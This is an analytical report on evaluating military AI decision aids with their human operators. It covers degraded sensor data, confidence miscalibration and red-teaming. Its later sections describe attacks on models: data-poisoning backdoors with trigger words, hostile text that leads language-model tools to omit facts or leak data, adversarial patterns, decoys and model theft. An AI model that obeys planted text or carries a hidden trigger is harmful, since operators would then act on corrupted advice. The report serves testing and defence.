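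The DASH-2 times come from Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the series. He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the machine also produced ten options while the people produced three. By his times, the machine was about 120 times faster. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the same team, put the speed gain at 16-fold in a statement that Collins (2026) quotes in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*. The option counts also conflict, as the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the machines produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The officials may have been counting different stages of the work, which is a good reason to define time to decision before a trial starts.

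None of these figures measures how long people need to check the machine's output. Two of the companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take one person nearly 17 hours. The tools ranked their solutions, so a crew could look at only the top few for each problem. The quality of the ranking therefore matters more than the number of solutions, because a crew is unlikely to see a good solution ranked 200th.

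Claude said that the machine's options in DASH-2 were not always viable, and gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the machine had proposed for use in cloudy weather. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and expected that a person would have to review the output for the foreseeable future. The Department of War reported that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That finding is useful to a developer, but a tester would also want to know what share of the invalid recommendations the crews caught.

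Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account of DASH-3, reports that 97% of the best tool's recommendations were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those that people produced. Ohlund added that his team saw no hallucinations (false outputs invented by the AI).

This comparison sets the best machine against typical people. Even if seven tools were equally good, one would score highest by luck. If 85% of each tool's plans were really viable and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would be about 93% on average. The actual number of plans may have been much larger, which would leave less room for luck, but the published accounts don't give it. They also don't report whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

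Preparation probably mattered more than luck. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, that people and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of weapons data. The company behind the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated all the written material into a form its software could use. People had to remember the briefing under pressure, and often forgot parts of it. They had an hour to solve problems that crossed into space, cyber and naval operations, although most had trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were also unclassified approximations of what these people normally use. The 97% therefore partly reflects the work of the company's engineers, which somebody would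 have to repeat whenever the data changed. The 48% may be well below what the same people achieve on familiar problems.

The conditions were demanding for the people but fairly easy for the machines. None of the published accounts mentions an enemy who jammed a sensor, falsified the data or tried to mislead the operators. The simulation software couldn't fully model weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for example by telling participants that an airfield had closed. Testers could measure recovery time as how long a crew takes to produce a new valid plan after such an announcement, but this would not show what happens when bad weather corrupts the data and nobody tells the crew.

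The Air Force has a reasonable case for the design. Ohlund argues, in Edwards (2026), *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, that future wars will span all these domains, so problems outside an air battle manager's usual work are realistic. Stress and short deadlines are also realistic, and joint operations were new to the machines as well. Ohlund was candid about the tools' limits, telling Breaking Defense that none was ready for operational use and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. An American participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to see the tools as a good starting point, with some outputs that were "about 80% solutions".

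The formula strengthens the Air Force's case in one respect. If 48% is a fair baseline, even a crew that accepted every machine plan unchecked would do better with the tool as long as more than 48% of its plans were viable. The tool could lose nearly half its accuracy in bad conditions and still help. But the margin is this large only because people did so poorly on their own. On a familiar task where a crew scores 90% alone, accepting every plan would make the team worse as soon as the machine fell below 90%.

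It is also unclear whether anyone scored the combined team in these experiments. The Department of War states that the final demonstrations of DASH-2 compared people working alone with people using the machines, but the quality results it gives are for the software. The 97% in DASH-3 is also a score for machine-generated recommendations. In the formula's terms, the Air Force has published a and the operators' unaided score, but not r or c. It may have the data, since researchers from its 711th Human Performance Wing recorded operator performance and workload during DASH-2. If not, a future experiment could measure r and c by mixing plans with a known flaw, such as an infrared weapon under cloud, into the machine's output and scoring the plans that crews finally choose.

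Public results from 2026 have not yet filled this gap. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that, after a larger follow-up in May, Ohlund said analysis was continuing and early trends showed much faster decisions. The most recent DASH experiment put a Space Force member in charge of a mixed crew, and ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes the workload data researchers collected. Lower workload could free people to catch more errors, but it could also mean they are checking less.

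### The same machine in different arrangements

A tool's own score would be enough to judge the team if every sensible way of combining the tool with a person gave much the same result. Singh and Szajnfarber, of George Washington University, tested this in a computer simulation of a route through a minefield. A drone scans the roads ahead, a person or an AI system classifies each road as clear or not clear, and a ground vehicle then takes one. The AI system is fast, but its accuracy varies a great deal with the terrain, while the person is slower and more consistent.

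Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* gives figures from an early version. The AI system takes one minute to classify a road, and a human expert takes 30. Driving along a road takes 20 minutes, and each mine met adds 40. With the AI system alone, the vehicle took 75.6 minutes on average to cross and met 0.26 mines per run. With human experts alone, it took 212 minutes and met none. In a third arrangement, a person spent five minutes reviewing the AI system's confidence in its classifications and passed a road to the expert if that confidence was no better than 50/50. The vehicle then took 101.8 minutes and again met no mines.

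The combination thus matched the human experts' safety in less than half the time. The exact times deserve little weight, because another slide in the same presentation gives 137 minutes for humans alone. The perfect safety record also depends on the AI system being unsure when it is wrong. The reviewer sends only doubtful cases to the expert, so a mine that the system confidently classified as clear road would be missed. Confident errors are common on unfamiliar terrain and under deliberate deception, so a test of this arrangement should include both.

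A later version compared many more arrangements. In one, the AI system could overrule the person's classification if it was clearly more confident. In another, the vehicle took the road the system chose unless the person vetoed it. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) report in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that changing only how the person was integrated changed the results significantly, while the technical performance stayed the same. Statistical significance means little here, since designers can run a simulation as often as they like. A more informative result is that some combinations performed outside the range between the person alone and the AI system alone, so a tester who has measured each separately can't assume that the team's performance will fall between the two.

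When Singh and Szajnfarber enlarged the map but kept mine density and confidence levels the same, some arrangements also became much better or worse relative to others. A trial on a small training area could therefore favour an arrangement that does badly over a longer route, even with the same software and terrain.

The simulated people follow rules the researchers wrote. One simulated reviewer, for example, requires less confidence from the AI system after each correct answer and 20% more after the vehicle meets a mine. Real soldiers may react more strongly, or not at all, so the simulation can't establish which arrangement is best in the field. In Singh's thesis, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust between the person and the machine. Singh proposes using such simulations to choose which arrangements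 to test with real people, which is sensible because rerunning a simulation costs far less than assembling another crew.

A test result therefore applies to how the operator and machine work together, as well as to the machine itself. If a unit tests a tool with an operator who must approve each recommendation, and later saves time by letting recommendations go ahead unless she objects, it needs to measure again how often she catches errors. When she is too busy to look, she would now let an error through instead of delaying the decision.

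## Testing with jammed, missing or unfamiliar sensor data

A team's catch rate on clear images is a poor predictor of its performance in fog. The machine makes more errors in fog, its confidence scores may not fall accordingly, and the operator may have to check its output against the same poor image. Testers therefore have to degrade the data in stages and measure the team again at each one.

### How bad data become bad advice

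A model is built to take the same set of inputs every time, so when a sensor fails, other software has to fill in the missing value, and the model may treat that value as evidence. Suppose a camera image puts the odds that an object is a vehicle at 4 to 1 (80%). If a working radar detects nothing there, that might cut the odds by a factor of ten, to 0.4 to 1 (29%). A jammed radar also detects nothing, but that isn't evidence either way, so the probability should stay at 80%. If the software records a zero in both cases, jamming can remove a real vehicle from the analyst's list.

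Many systems fuse data from several sensors, which works only if the sensors' positions and times for the same object match. At a range of 10 kilometres, a radar that points half a degree off places an object 87 metres from its true position. If two sensors' clocks differ by three seconds, their positions for a lorry moving at 60 km/h will be 50 metres apart. The software may then report one lorry as two, or attach the radar's track of a military lorry to a civilian one beside it. Ukraine's Zvook network locates aircraft by finding where the bearings from several microphones cross, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank report from March 2025. If somebody knocked one microphone out of alignment, the crossing point would move even though every microphone still worked.

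When a link breaks, a display may keep showing the last position it received. After ten minutes, a vehicle that can drive at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 6.7 kilometres of that point. The old position looks the same as a current one, so the operator has little reason to doubt it unless the display shows how old it is.

Confidence scores often fail to reveal these problems because they usually compare only the answers the model knows. The model gives each possible answer i a raw score zᵢ, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

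pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A model that can answer only launcher, tank or lorry might give a picture of a building crane raw scores of 5, 2 and 1, which convert to 94% confidence that it is a launcher. Because the model has no answer for "something else", the 94% shows only that the crane looks more like a launcher than like a tank or a lorry. Models can't reliably detect that an input is unlike their training data, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). Inputs can also become unlike the training data gradually, as when dirt builds up on a sensor, or after a routine update to the sensor's software.

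### Two models that met unfamiliar images

An Air Force test shows how far a model's confidence can diverge from its accuracy. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published in December 2021, reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental target-recognition model. The model first received data from a sensor looking for one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own confidence was 90%.

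The 65-point gap matters more to a team than the 25% alone, because an operator who reviewed only low-confidence detections would have missed most of the errors. The minefield arrangement that sent only doubtful roads to a human expert would fail in the same way.

Simpson attributed the poor performance to the wrong training data, which is plausible. But the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused it or which images the developers should collect next. The figures are also rough and come from a talk that didn't give the number of images they were based on.

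Maven's accuracy has repeatedly fallen in new places. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, told The Wire China that models that had become good enough in the desert dropped to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, they failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. They also could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing battle damage.

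Bloomberg published the best-known figures in February 2024. *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, in The Kyiv Independent, summarises them: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's accuracy was only 30% in snow. These figures and Manson's later ones probably share sources, since she reported on Maven for Bloomberg. The Bloomberg figures don't include soldiers' accuracy in snow. Snow hides tanks from people too, so the gap in winter could be wider or narrower than the overall 24 points.

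It is also unclear what "correctly identify" means here. If Maven marks 100 objects as tanks and 60 of them are, its precision is 60%. If 100 tanks are present and it marks 60 of them, its recall is 60%. Testers need both figures, because analysts have less chance to correct a missed tank than an object wrongly marked as one.

Maven's accuracy recovered after the US team collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the models. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that by May 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, including 267 on its busiest day. The retraining was a success, but it took up to three months at the start of a war. Images of tanks lined up on a road may also have done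 little to help the models detect tanks hidden under trees.

The 30% figure therefore does not show how Maven performs in snow today. But target recognition remains difficult in other settings. US developers began collecting images of Chinese ships in 2023, and in 2025 they showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition on the drones themselves had still not succeeded. One obstacle is that some boats carry only one camera, and a drop of sea spray can interrupt its tracking.

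### A stepwise degradation test

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can change the output. The department's companion volume, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers methods for finding the boundaries at which a system fails. But it excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so testers of a system like Maven have to borrow those methods.

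The test starts with a list of conditions the unit expects to meet, such as fog, snow, darkness, a dirty lens, a new viewing angle, jammed satellite navigation or a broken link. Each condition needs a physical scale, such as visibility in metres, the share of video frames lost or the age of the data in seconds. A commander can compare a limit of "800 metres' visibility" with the weather forecast, but "moderate fog" is too vague for that.

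Testers then worsen one condition at a time while keeping the others normal. They can first run the machine alone on recorded images with known answers, which costs little. Using the same images at every step prevents differences in image difficulty from skewing the results. Software can add fog or remove frames. But real fog and snow also change shadows, heat and the look of the ground, so testers should check some steps against real images from those conditions.

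The first runs show roughly where the machine's accuracy drops. Operators then join for the steps on either side of the drop, a clear baseline and the worst case. The table gives invented percentages for fog, assuming operators accept 95% of the machine's right answers at every step.

| Fog step | Machine accuracy | Machine confidence | Catch rate | Team accuracy | Operator without the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
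| 0 (clear) | 90 | 92 | 40 | 90 | 80 |
| 1 | 88 | 91 | 35 | 88 | 79 |
| 2 | 85 | 90 | 30 | 85 | 76 |
| 3 | 45 | 89 | 20 | 54 | 66 |
| 4 (dense) | 30 | 88 | 10 | 36 | 50 |

Accuracy drops sharply between severity steps 2 and 3, while confidence hardly changes. The catch rate also declines, and from step 3 the operator would do better without the machine. The unit should therefore stop relying on it somewhere between those two steps, and testers could add finer steps there to find the limit.

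An average would hide all of this. Suppose 60% of the test images are clear, 20% are at step 1, 10% at step 2 and 5% at each of the last two. The team would average 84% accuracy and operators alone 77%, and someone who saw only those two numbers would recommend the machine for all weather. Maven's published figures can mislead in the same way. If its accuracy is 60% without snow and 30% with it, its average would be 58.5% on a test set with snow in 5% of images, but 36% in a winter campaign with snow in 80% of them.

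Conditions also have to be tested in combination, but six conditions with five steps each have 15,625 combinations. It makes sense to begin with pairs that occur together, such as snow and long nights, and pairs in which one condition removes the backup for the other. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes some Ukrainian drones that navigate by landmarks when jamming blocks satellite signals. Jamming or snow alone may do little harm to such a drone, but if snow covers the landmarks while satellite signals are jammed, the drone could get lost. Testers would miss this if they measured the loss from each condition separately and added the two.

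Measuring a catch rate takes more cases than testers might expect, because only the machine's errors count towards it. To estimate a catch rate of about 40% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, testers need about 92 errors, since 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1² ≈ 92. A machine with 90% accuracy makes that many errors in about 920 cases, while at step 3 about 170 cases are enough. Testers can save time by planting extra errors in the clear condition, but operators who see many errors become more suspicious and catch a larger share of them than they would in service.

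### Whether the operator shares the failed sensor

A human check is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the machine's. Suppose fog spoils one image in five. On those images the machine errs 70% of the time and an unaided operator 60%, while on the rest they err 10% and 20% of the time. Both are then wrong on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 10% of images. A tester who multiplied their overall error rates, 22% for the machine and 28% for the operator, would expect only about 6%. The errors overlap more than that because the same fog affects both, even before the machine's advice has influenced the operator.

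Testers can measure how much an independent view helps by running the same degraded cases with two groups. One group sees only the images the machine used, and the other also has a second source, such as a ground observer or a camera at another angle. If a second source raised the catch rate from 20% to 60% at step 3 of the fog test, the team's accuracy would rise from 54% to 76%. This is more than the 66% the operator achieved alone, so the machine would be worth using again.

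Sources that look separate often depend on the same sensor. A Patriot operator can override the computer, but as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains, the computer's picture of the sky comes from the battery's radar. An override based only on that picture is not an independent check. Many Ukrainian radars stay off to avoid attracting attack and come on only after an acoustic alert from a network such as Zvook, according to CSIS. The radar can then check for a false alert, but it stays off if the microphones miss an aircraft. Zvook also needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, so misses are most likely just after the enemy introduces one.

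An independent view helps only if the operator has time to use it. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds. Testers should run both groups at the pace the unit will work at. Otherwise, the test may show a benefit from a second camera feed that operators wouldn't have time to check in the field.

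### Jamming and terminal guidance in Ukraine

Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot before the drone reaches its target. Ukraine increasingly relies on terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Reuters report (Hunder, 2025), describes drones that lock onto a target's image in their camera and keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. One pilot said that without this help he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

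The published gains from autonomous navigation are large but uncertain. CSIS reports that it raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The report draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell such systems, and it does not compare similar missions with and without the software. Its baseline may also be too low. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* says that an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that hit rates for manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50%. From that baseline, a rise to 70–80% would multiply successes by 1.4 to 2.7, which is still well worth having but less than the three or four times that CSIS gives.

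Evidence from 2026 is stronger on how widely Ukraine uses the technology than on how well it works. A defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. This suggests commanders find the guidance useful, although the source gave no hit rate. Trench Art, a commentator's newsletter, claims terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem.

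That goes too far, because the guidance makes the drone depend on its camera instead of its radio link. According to CSIS, fog, rain, snow and darkness can significantly reduce the effectiveness of ordinary optical and infrared sensors. A test with jamming in clear air would show the guidance at its best, so jamming and fog are the first conditions to test in combination.

Terminal guidance also affects when a person can catch an error. A pilot who mistakes a tractor for a tank can break off the attack while the link works, but once it fails she cannot, however skilled she is. Testers should score separately whether the pilot chose a legitimate target and whether the drone hit the object she chose, because a high hit rate could otherwise conceal accurate strikes on the wrong vehicles. The problem is greater with the Hornet. Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area over 100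 miles away and use AI to direct them onto targets as they find them, according to a Janes weapons expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). If the link is down by then, nobody will have seen the target before the strike.

Results from jamming tests also soon go out of date. Skydio's X2 drone followed US military requirements from the early 2010s, when enemies did little jamming, and its fixed radio frequencies made it easy to jam in Ukraine in 2022. Defences against jamming improve just as fast. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* reports that Russian guided bombs first had four-element antennas to resist jamming and now widely carry 16-element ones. A test report should therefore give the date and type of the jamming, because the result may be of little use a year later.

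### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

If an aid's reliability changes with the conditions, an obvious remedy is to tell the operator how reliable it currently is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, using a simulated aid that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. The aid sends a signal to a target, and a friendly soldier's transponder answers it. If the aid receives no answer, it reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

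The 24 participants identified targets with and without the aid, whose reliability varied during the experiment. Half of them knew how reliable it was at each stage. Wang and colleagues measured reliance through response bias, a person's willingness to call a target hostile, which is separate from the ability to tell friend from enemy. Someone who relies on the aid appropriately should be more willing to shoot at an "unknown" when the aid is reliable than when it isn't. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who had to work it out.

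This is good reason to tell operators, although 12 people in each group is a small sample and shooting at simulated figures carries no real danger. The harder problem in the field is finding a true figure to give them. Let h be the share of targets that are hostile, with the rest friendly, and w the share of friends with working transponders. The chance that an "unknown" target is hostile is then

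h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − w)).

If half the targets are hostile and 95% of the friends' transponders work, an "unknown" is hostile 95% of the time. If damage or jamming cuts the share of working transponders to 60%, an "unknown" is hostile only 71% of the time, but the aid's display looks the same. Soldiers trained on the first figure would shoot too readily. The West Point cadets' response to the "well tested" label suggests that people may act on an outdated figure as readily as on a current one. Testers can check this by changing the aid's reliability during a trial without updating the figure, and measuring how long operators take to notice.

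### Detecting unfamiliar data

Software can try to detect when a model's reliability has changed. The simplest detector flags images on which the model's confidence is low, but it would have missed most of the Air Force model's errors. A second kind uses the features the model extracts from an image to measure how different the image is from the training images. A third flags images on which several models disagree. The last two methods can catch broad changes, such as snow across the whole scene, though models with the same gap in their training data may agree on a wrong answer.

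These detectors are weaker when the image looks familiar but its meaning has changed. A tank without its turret still looks much like a tank, and a civilian lorry with rockets hidden under its cover looks like any other lorry. A frozen video feed is even harder for them to catch, because every frame may look just like the training data. Detecting it requires a much simpler check that compares the latest frame's timestamp with the current time.

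False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. At a base where 2% of images are unfamiliar, it would give 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones for every 1,000 images. An analyst who took two minutes to check each warning would spend more than two hours on them. Because nearly three-quarters would be false, she would probably learn to dismiss them. If her unit then moved to a country where half the images were unfamiliar, she would still be in the habit of ignoring warnings, even though 95% of them would now be correct.

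Counting flags over many images reduces this problem. With the same detector, 200 familiar images would produce about ten flags, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 20. If a quarter of the images became unfamiliar, the count would rise to about 52. A single warning that conditions have changed could then replace dozens of warnings about individual images. False alarms would be more common than this calculation implies because successive images of the same place resemble each other. Testers should therefore use real image sequences to set the number of flags that triggers a warning. The count also can't catch one strange vehicle in an ordinary scene.

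The National Academies recommend testing a monitor by making the model fail and checking that the monitor notices. They had a hidden attack on the model in mind, but fog or a new region works equally well. Testers of a team also have to check whether the warning improves the operator's decisions. At step 4 of the fog test, a warning that raised the catch rate from 10% to 40% would add 21 points to the team's accuracy. If false warnings in clear weather made the operator accept 92% of good advice instead of 95%, the team would lose 2.7 points there. With these figures, the monitor would improve the team's overall accuracy if the team met more than about one day of dense fog for every eight clear days. If errors in fog killed more people than errors in clear weather, the monitor would be worth using with fewer foggy days.

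## Testing against deliberate attacks on the machine

A monitor that detects snow or a new region may miss a deliberate attack, because an enemy who has studied the monitor can adjust the attack until it triggers no warning. Testers therefore also need a red team, a group authorised to attack the system to find its weaknesses, and must decide what that group may know and access. A useful starting point is the US standards institute's classification (NIST, 2025), which groups attacks by when in the model's life they happen, what the attacker wants to achieve, and what the attacker knows and can access.

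### What an enemy could attack

An adversarial example is an image with a small change, chosen by an attacker, that makes the model's answer wrong. Changing the digital image would require access to the computer network, so on the battlefield the enemy is more likely to change the object itself, for example with paint or a printed pattern. The change then has to work at all the distances, angles and light levels at which the sensor might record the object. Decoys are instead meant to make the model detect a target where there is none, and a good decoy also fools the analyst.

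Corrupted training data can give a model a backdoor that makes it behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal the backdoor unless the trigger is in the test data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared. Any operator would notice gibberish, but a backdoor that changed one place name in a summary could go unnoticed for months.

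The enemy may be able to corrupt Maven's training data without breaking into a database. Maven's developers improve its models using analysts' judgments, so a decoy that analysts accept as a launcher could become a training example and make the next version more likely to accept similar decoys.

Stealing a model lets the enemy rehearse other attacks in private, though the theft itself does not disturb the operator. A thief might take the model from captured equipment or a careless supplier, or send it many inputs and train a copy on the outputs. According to ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool*, a contractor and West Point's robotics centre are building a tool that attempts such thefts to find out which model designs and training methods are most vulnerable.

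One weakness specific to language-model tools is that they may treat text they are supposed to summarise as an instruction. Hostile text in a captured document or web page could lead the tool to leave out a fact or favour a conclusion. ExecutiveGov mentions an experiment in which such text made ChatGPT leak personal data from a connected Google Drive account. The danger grows when a tool can act as well as write. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft edition of its classification that focuses on these "agentic" systems, and it is taking comments until 18 December.

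| Attack | What the enemy must know | What the enemy must reach | What the operator would see | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered object | The type of sensor and model, ideally the model itself | The object | No detection, or a wrong label on an object with odd markings | Several kinds of sensor, and spot checks of images without detections |
| Decoy | What the model and the analysts look for | A place the sensor will search | An ordinary detection | A different kind of sensor, and a record of how the object has moved |
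| Corrupted training data | Where the data come from and when developers retrain | A data source, a supplier or the scene being filmed | Normal performance until the trigger appears | Records of each item's origin, protected test data and an older model to go back to |
| Theft of the model | Where copies are, or how to send the model inputs | A supplier, captured equipment or the model's interface | Nothing | Limits on queries, encrypted copies and a plan to replace the model |
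| Hostile text | What the tool reads | A document, message or web page | A fluent summary with something missing or wrong | Links from each claim to its source, and human approval before the tool acts |

None of these defences is guaranteed to work. NIST points out that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the formal security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, and that researchers have begun to prove limits on what some common defences can achieve. Engineers mostly adopt a defence because it has worked so far, and a new attack may defeat it.

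### The sceptical case from RAND

The best-known demonstrations of these attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the camera and often had access to the model. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the think tank RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined how well such attacks would work in a war. They imagined US forces using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals to search for a valuable target that an enemy wanted to hide. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

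In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, a simple model classified small photographs with 73% accuracy. An attacker with an exact copy of the model cut this to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data cut it to 18%. The researchers recommend keeping training data and model details secret, but here secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. They suggest that the photographs may have been so uniform that the attacker could easily train a similar model. An enemy would probably find it harder to collect images like those from a military sensor.

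The attacker in that experiment could change every pixel, which an enemy in the field usually can't do. Zhang and colleagues therefore drove a Jeep around a site with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had full knowledge of three detection models and designed patterns to confuse them. When they added the patterns digitally to images, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patterns sometimes stopped the models from locating the Jeep correctly, but only when the drone was below about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera couldn't resolve the patterns from higher up.

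With the same lens, a pattern has to grow in proportion to its distance from the sensor, so one that needs to be a metre wide at 30 metres would have to be ten metres wide at 300. Zhang and colleagues expect an enemy would need patterns at least the size of football fields against sensors much further away.

Distance is only one of several obstacles. Suppose a pattern works 95% of the time in the laboratory. If the drone is close enough on 40% of flights, has a suitable angle on half of those, and carries a second sensor that misses the target 30% of the time, the attack succeeds on 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 5.7% of flights. This calculation assumes that the enemy can't choose the conditions. An enemy who knows that drones always fly low along one valley can put the pattern there, which largely removes the obstacles of distance and angle.

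Simulated reflectors on vehicles reduced a radar detection model's score from 57% to 32%. After Zhang and colleagues retrained the model on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56%. Reflectors also produce bright spots that attract attention.

In a test on recorded voices, crude tampering did more damage than a sophisticated attack. A model's accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 82% to 70% under the sophisticated attack, to 56% with added static and to 32% when the recording had a lower sampling rate. The comparison is not quite fair, because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool transcription software rather than speaker identification. Still, a red team that tried only sophisticated attacks would have missed the largest drop in accuracy.

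### Where the sceptical case is weaker

The study's argument about distance is strong for satellites and high-flying aircraft, but it does not apply to a small drone that steers itself onto a target. Such a drone has to pass through the last 30 metres, where the printed patterns sometimes worked, and by then it may have lost the link to its pilot.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate that, even if an attack succeeded on 99% of video frames, the model would correctly identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. That is one frame in 100 at 30 frames a second. But as they acknowledge in a note, the estimate assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. Successive frames look almost the same, so a pattern that causes an error in one will often cause an error in the next. The model might miss the vehicle for a minute, then detect it repeatedly after the drone turns. Testers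 should use continuous video and record the longest gap between detections, since a vehicle can drive out of sight during a gap.

The study also leaves out decoys and attacks through the computer network. Decoys may be more practical for an enemy, who can copy an object's general appearance without knowing anything about the model.

Zhang and colleagues put much of their hope in combining sensors, because a printed pattern does not affect radar. But they warn against a simple majority vote, citing the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of its three kinds of sensor failed to identify her correctly, so a vote would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movements each time. A better system would keep one record of each object even when its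 label changes. A red team can test this by attacking one sensor and then two, and checking whether the display shows the operator that the sensors' readings conflict.

Some defences do more harm than good in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues split the training data among three models, so that two would be in reserve if the enemy stole the one in service. Because each model learned from less data, its accuracy under attack was only 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

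Scrambling the images before the model processed them made attacks much less effective, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 20 points. Even if scrambling stopped every attack, the model would score only 53% on all images. Without scrambling, it would score 73% on ordinary images and 18% on attacked ones. If p is the share of images attacked, scrambling improves overall accuracy only when 73 − 55p < 53, or when the enemy attacks more than about 36% of the images. The enemy is unlikely to attack that large a share across a whole battlefield, but could do so among the few images that show a valuable target.

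### DARPA's SABER programme

Field trials with an active opponent can show how much of this holds outside the laboratory. In *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*, Cooper (2024) describes a late 2023 trial in South Australia in which Australian scientists simulated electronic attacks, attacks on cameras and interference with navigation against British and American robotic ground vehicles. A Pentagon official called this rigorous red teaming, but Cooper gives no success rates.

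The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has since begun a larger effort, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). Its premise, stated in DARPA's *SABER*, is that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA and RAND agree that laboratory results are a poor guide to the battlefield. RAND infers that the risk is lower than those results suggest, while DARPA wants to measure the risk.

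*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation by the Army officer who manages the programme, describes a red team that will combine physical tricks, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. For instance, jamming could cut a drone off from its pilot, and false sensor data could then mislead the software that takes over. RAND tested attacks one at a time, which is a good reason not to treat its answer as final.

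SABER plans two nine-month exercises, each with field experiments after one, three, six and nine months. The first concerns an autonomous ground vehicle and the second a small helicopter-like drone. Bastian's presentation lists cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and satellite navigation for the ground vehicle. The drone has a visible-light camera and possibly a thermal one. A prospective bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough. DARPA replied in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team will have to consider effects on several sensors.

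The red team will work with different levels of access, which DARPA calls white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box. In common usage, a white-box attacker has the whole model, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the answers. A hidden-box attacker presumably can't do even that. DARPA will also experiment with how noticeable the attacks are and with poisoned training data.

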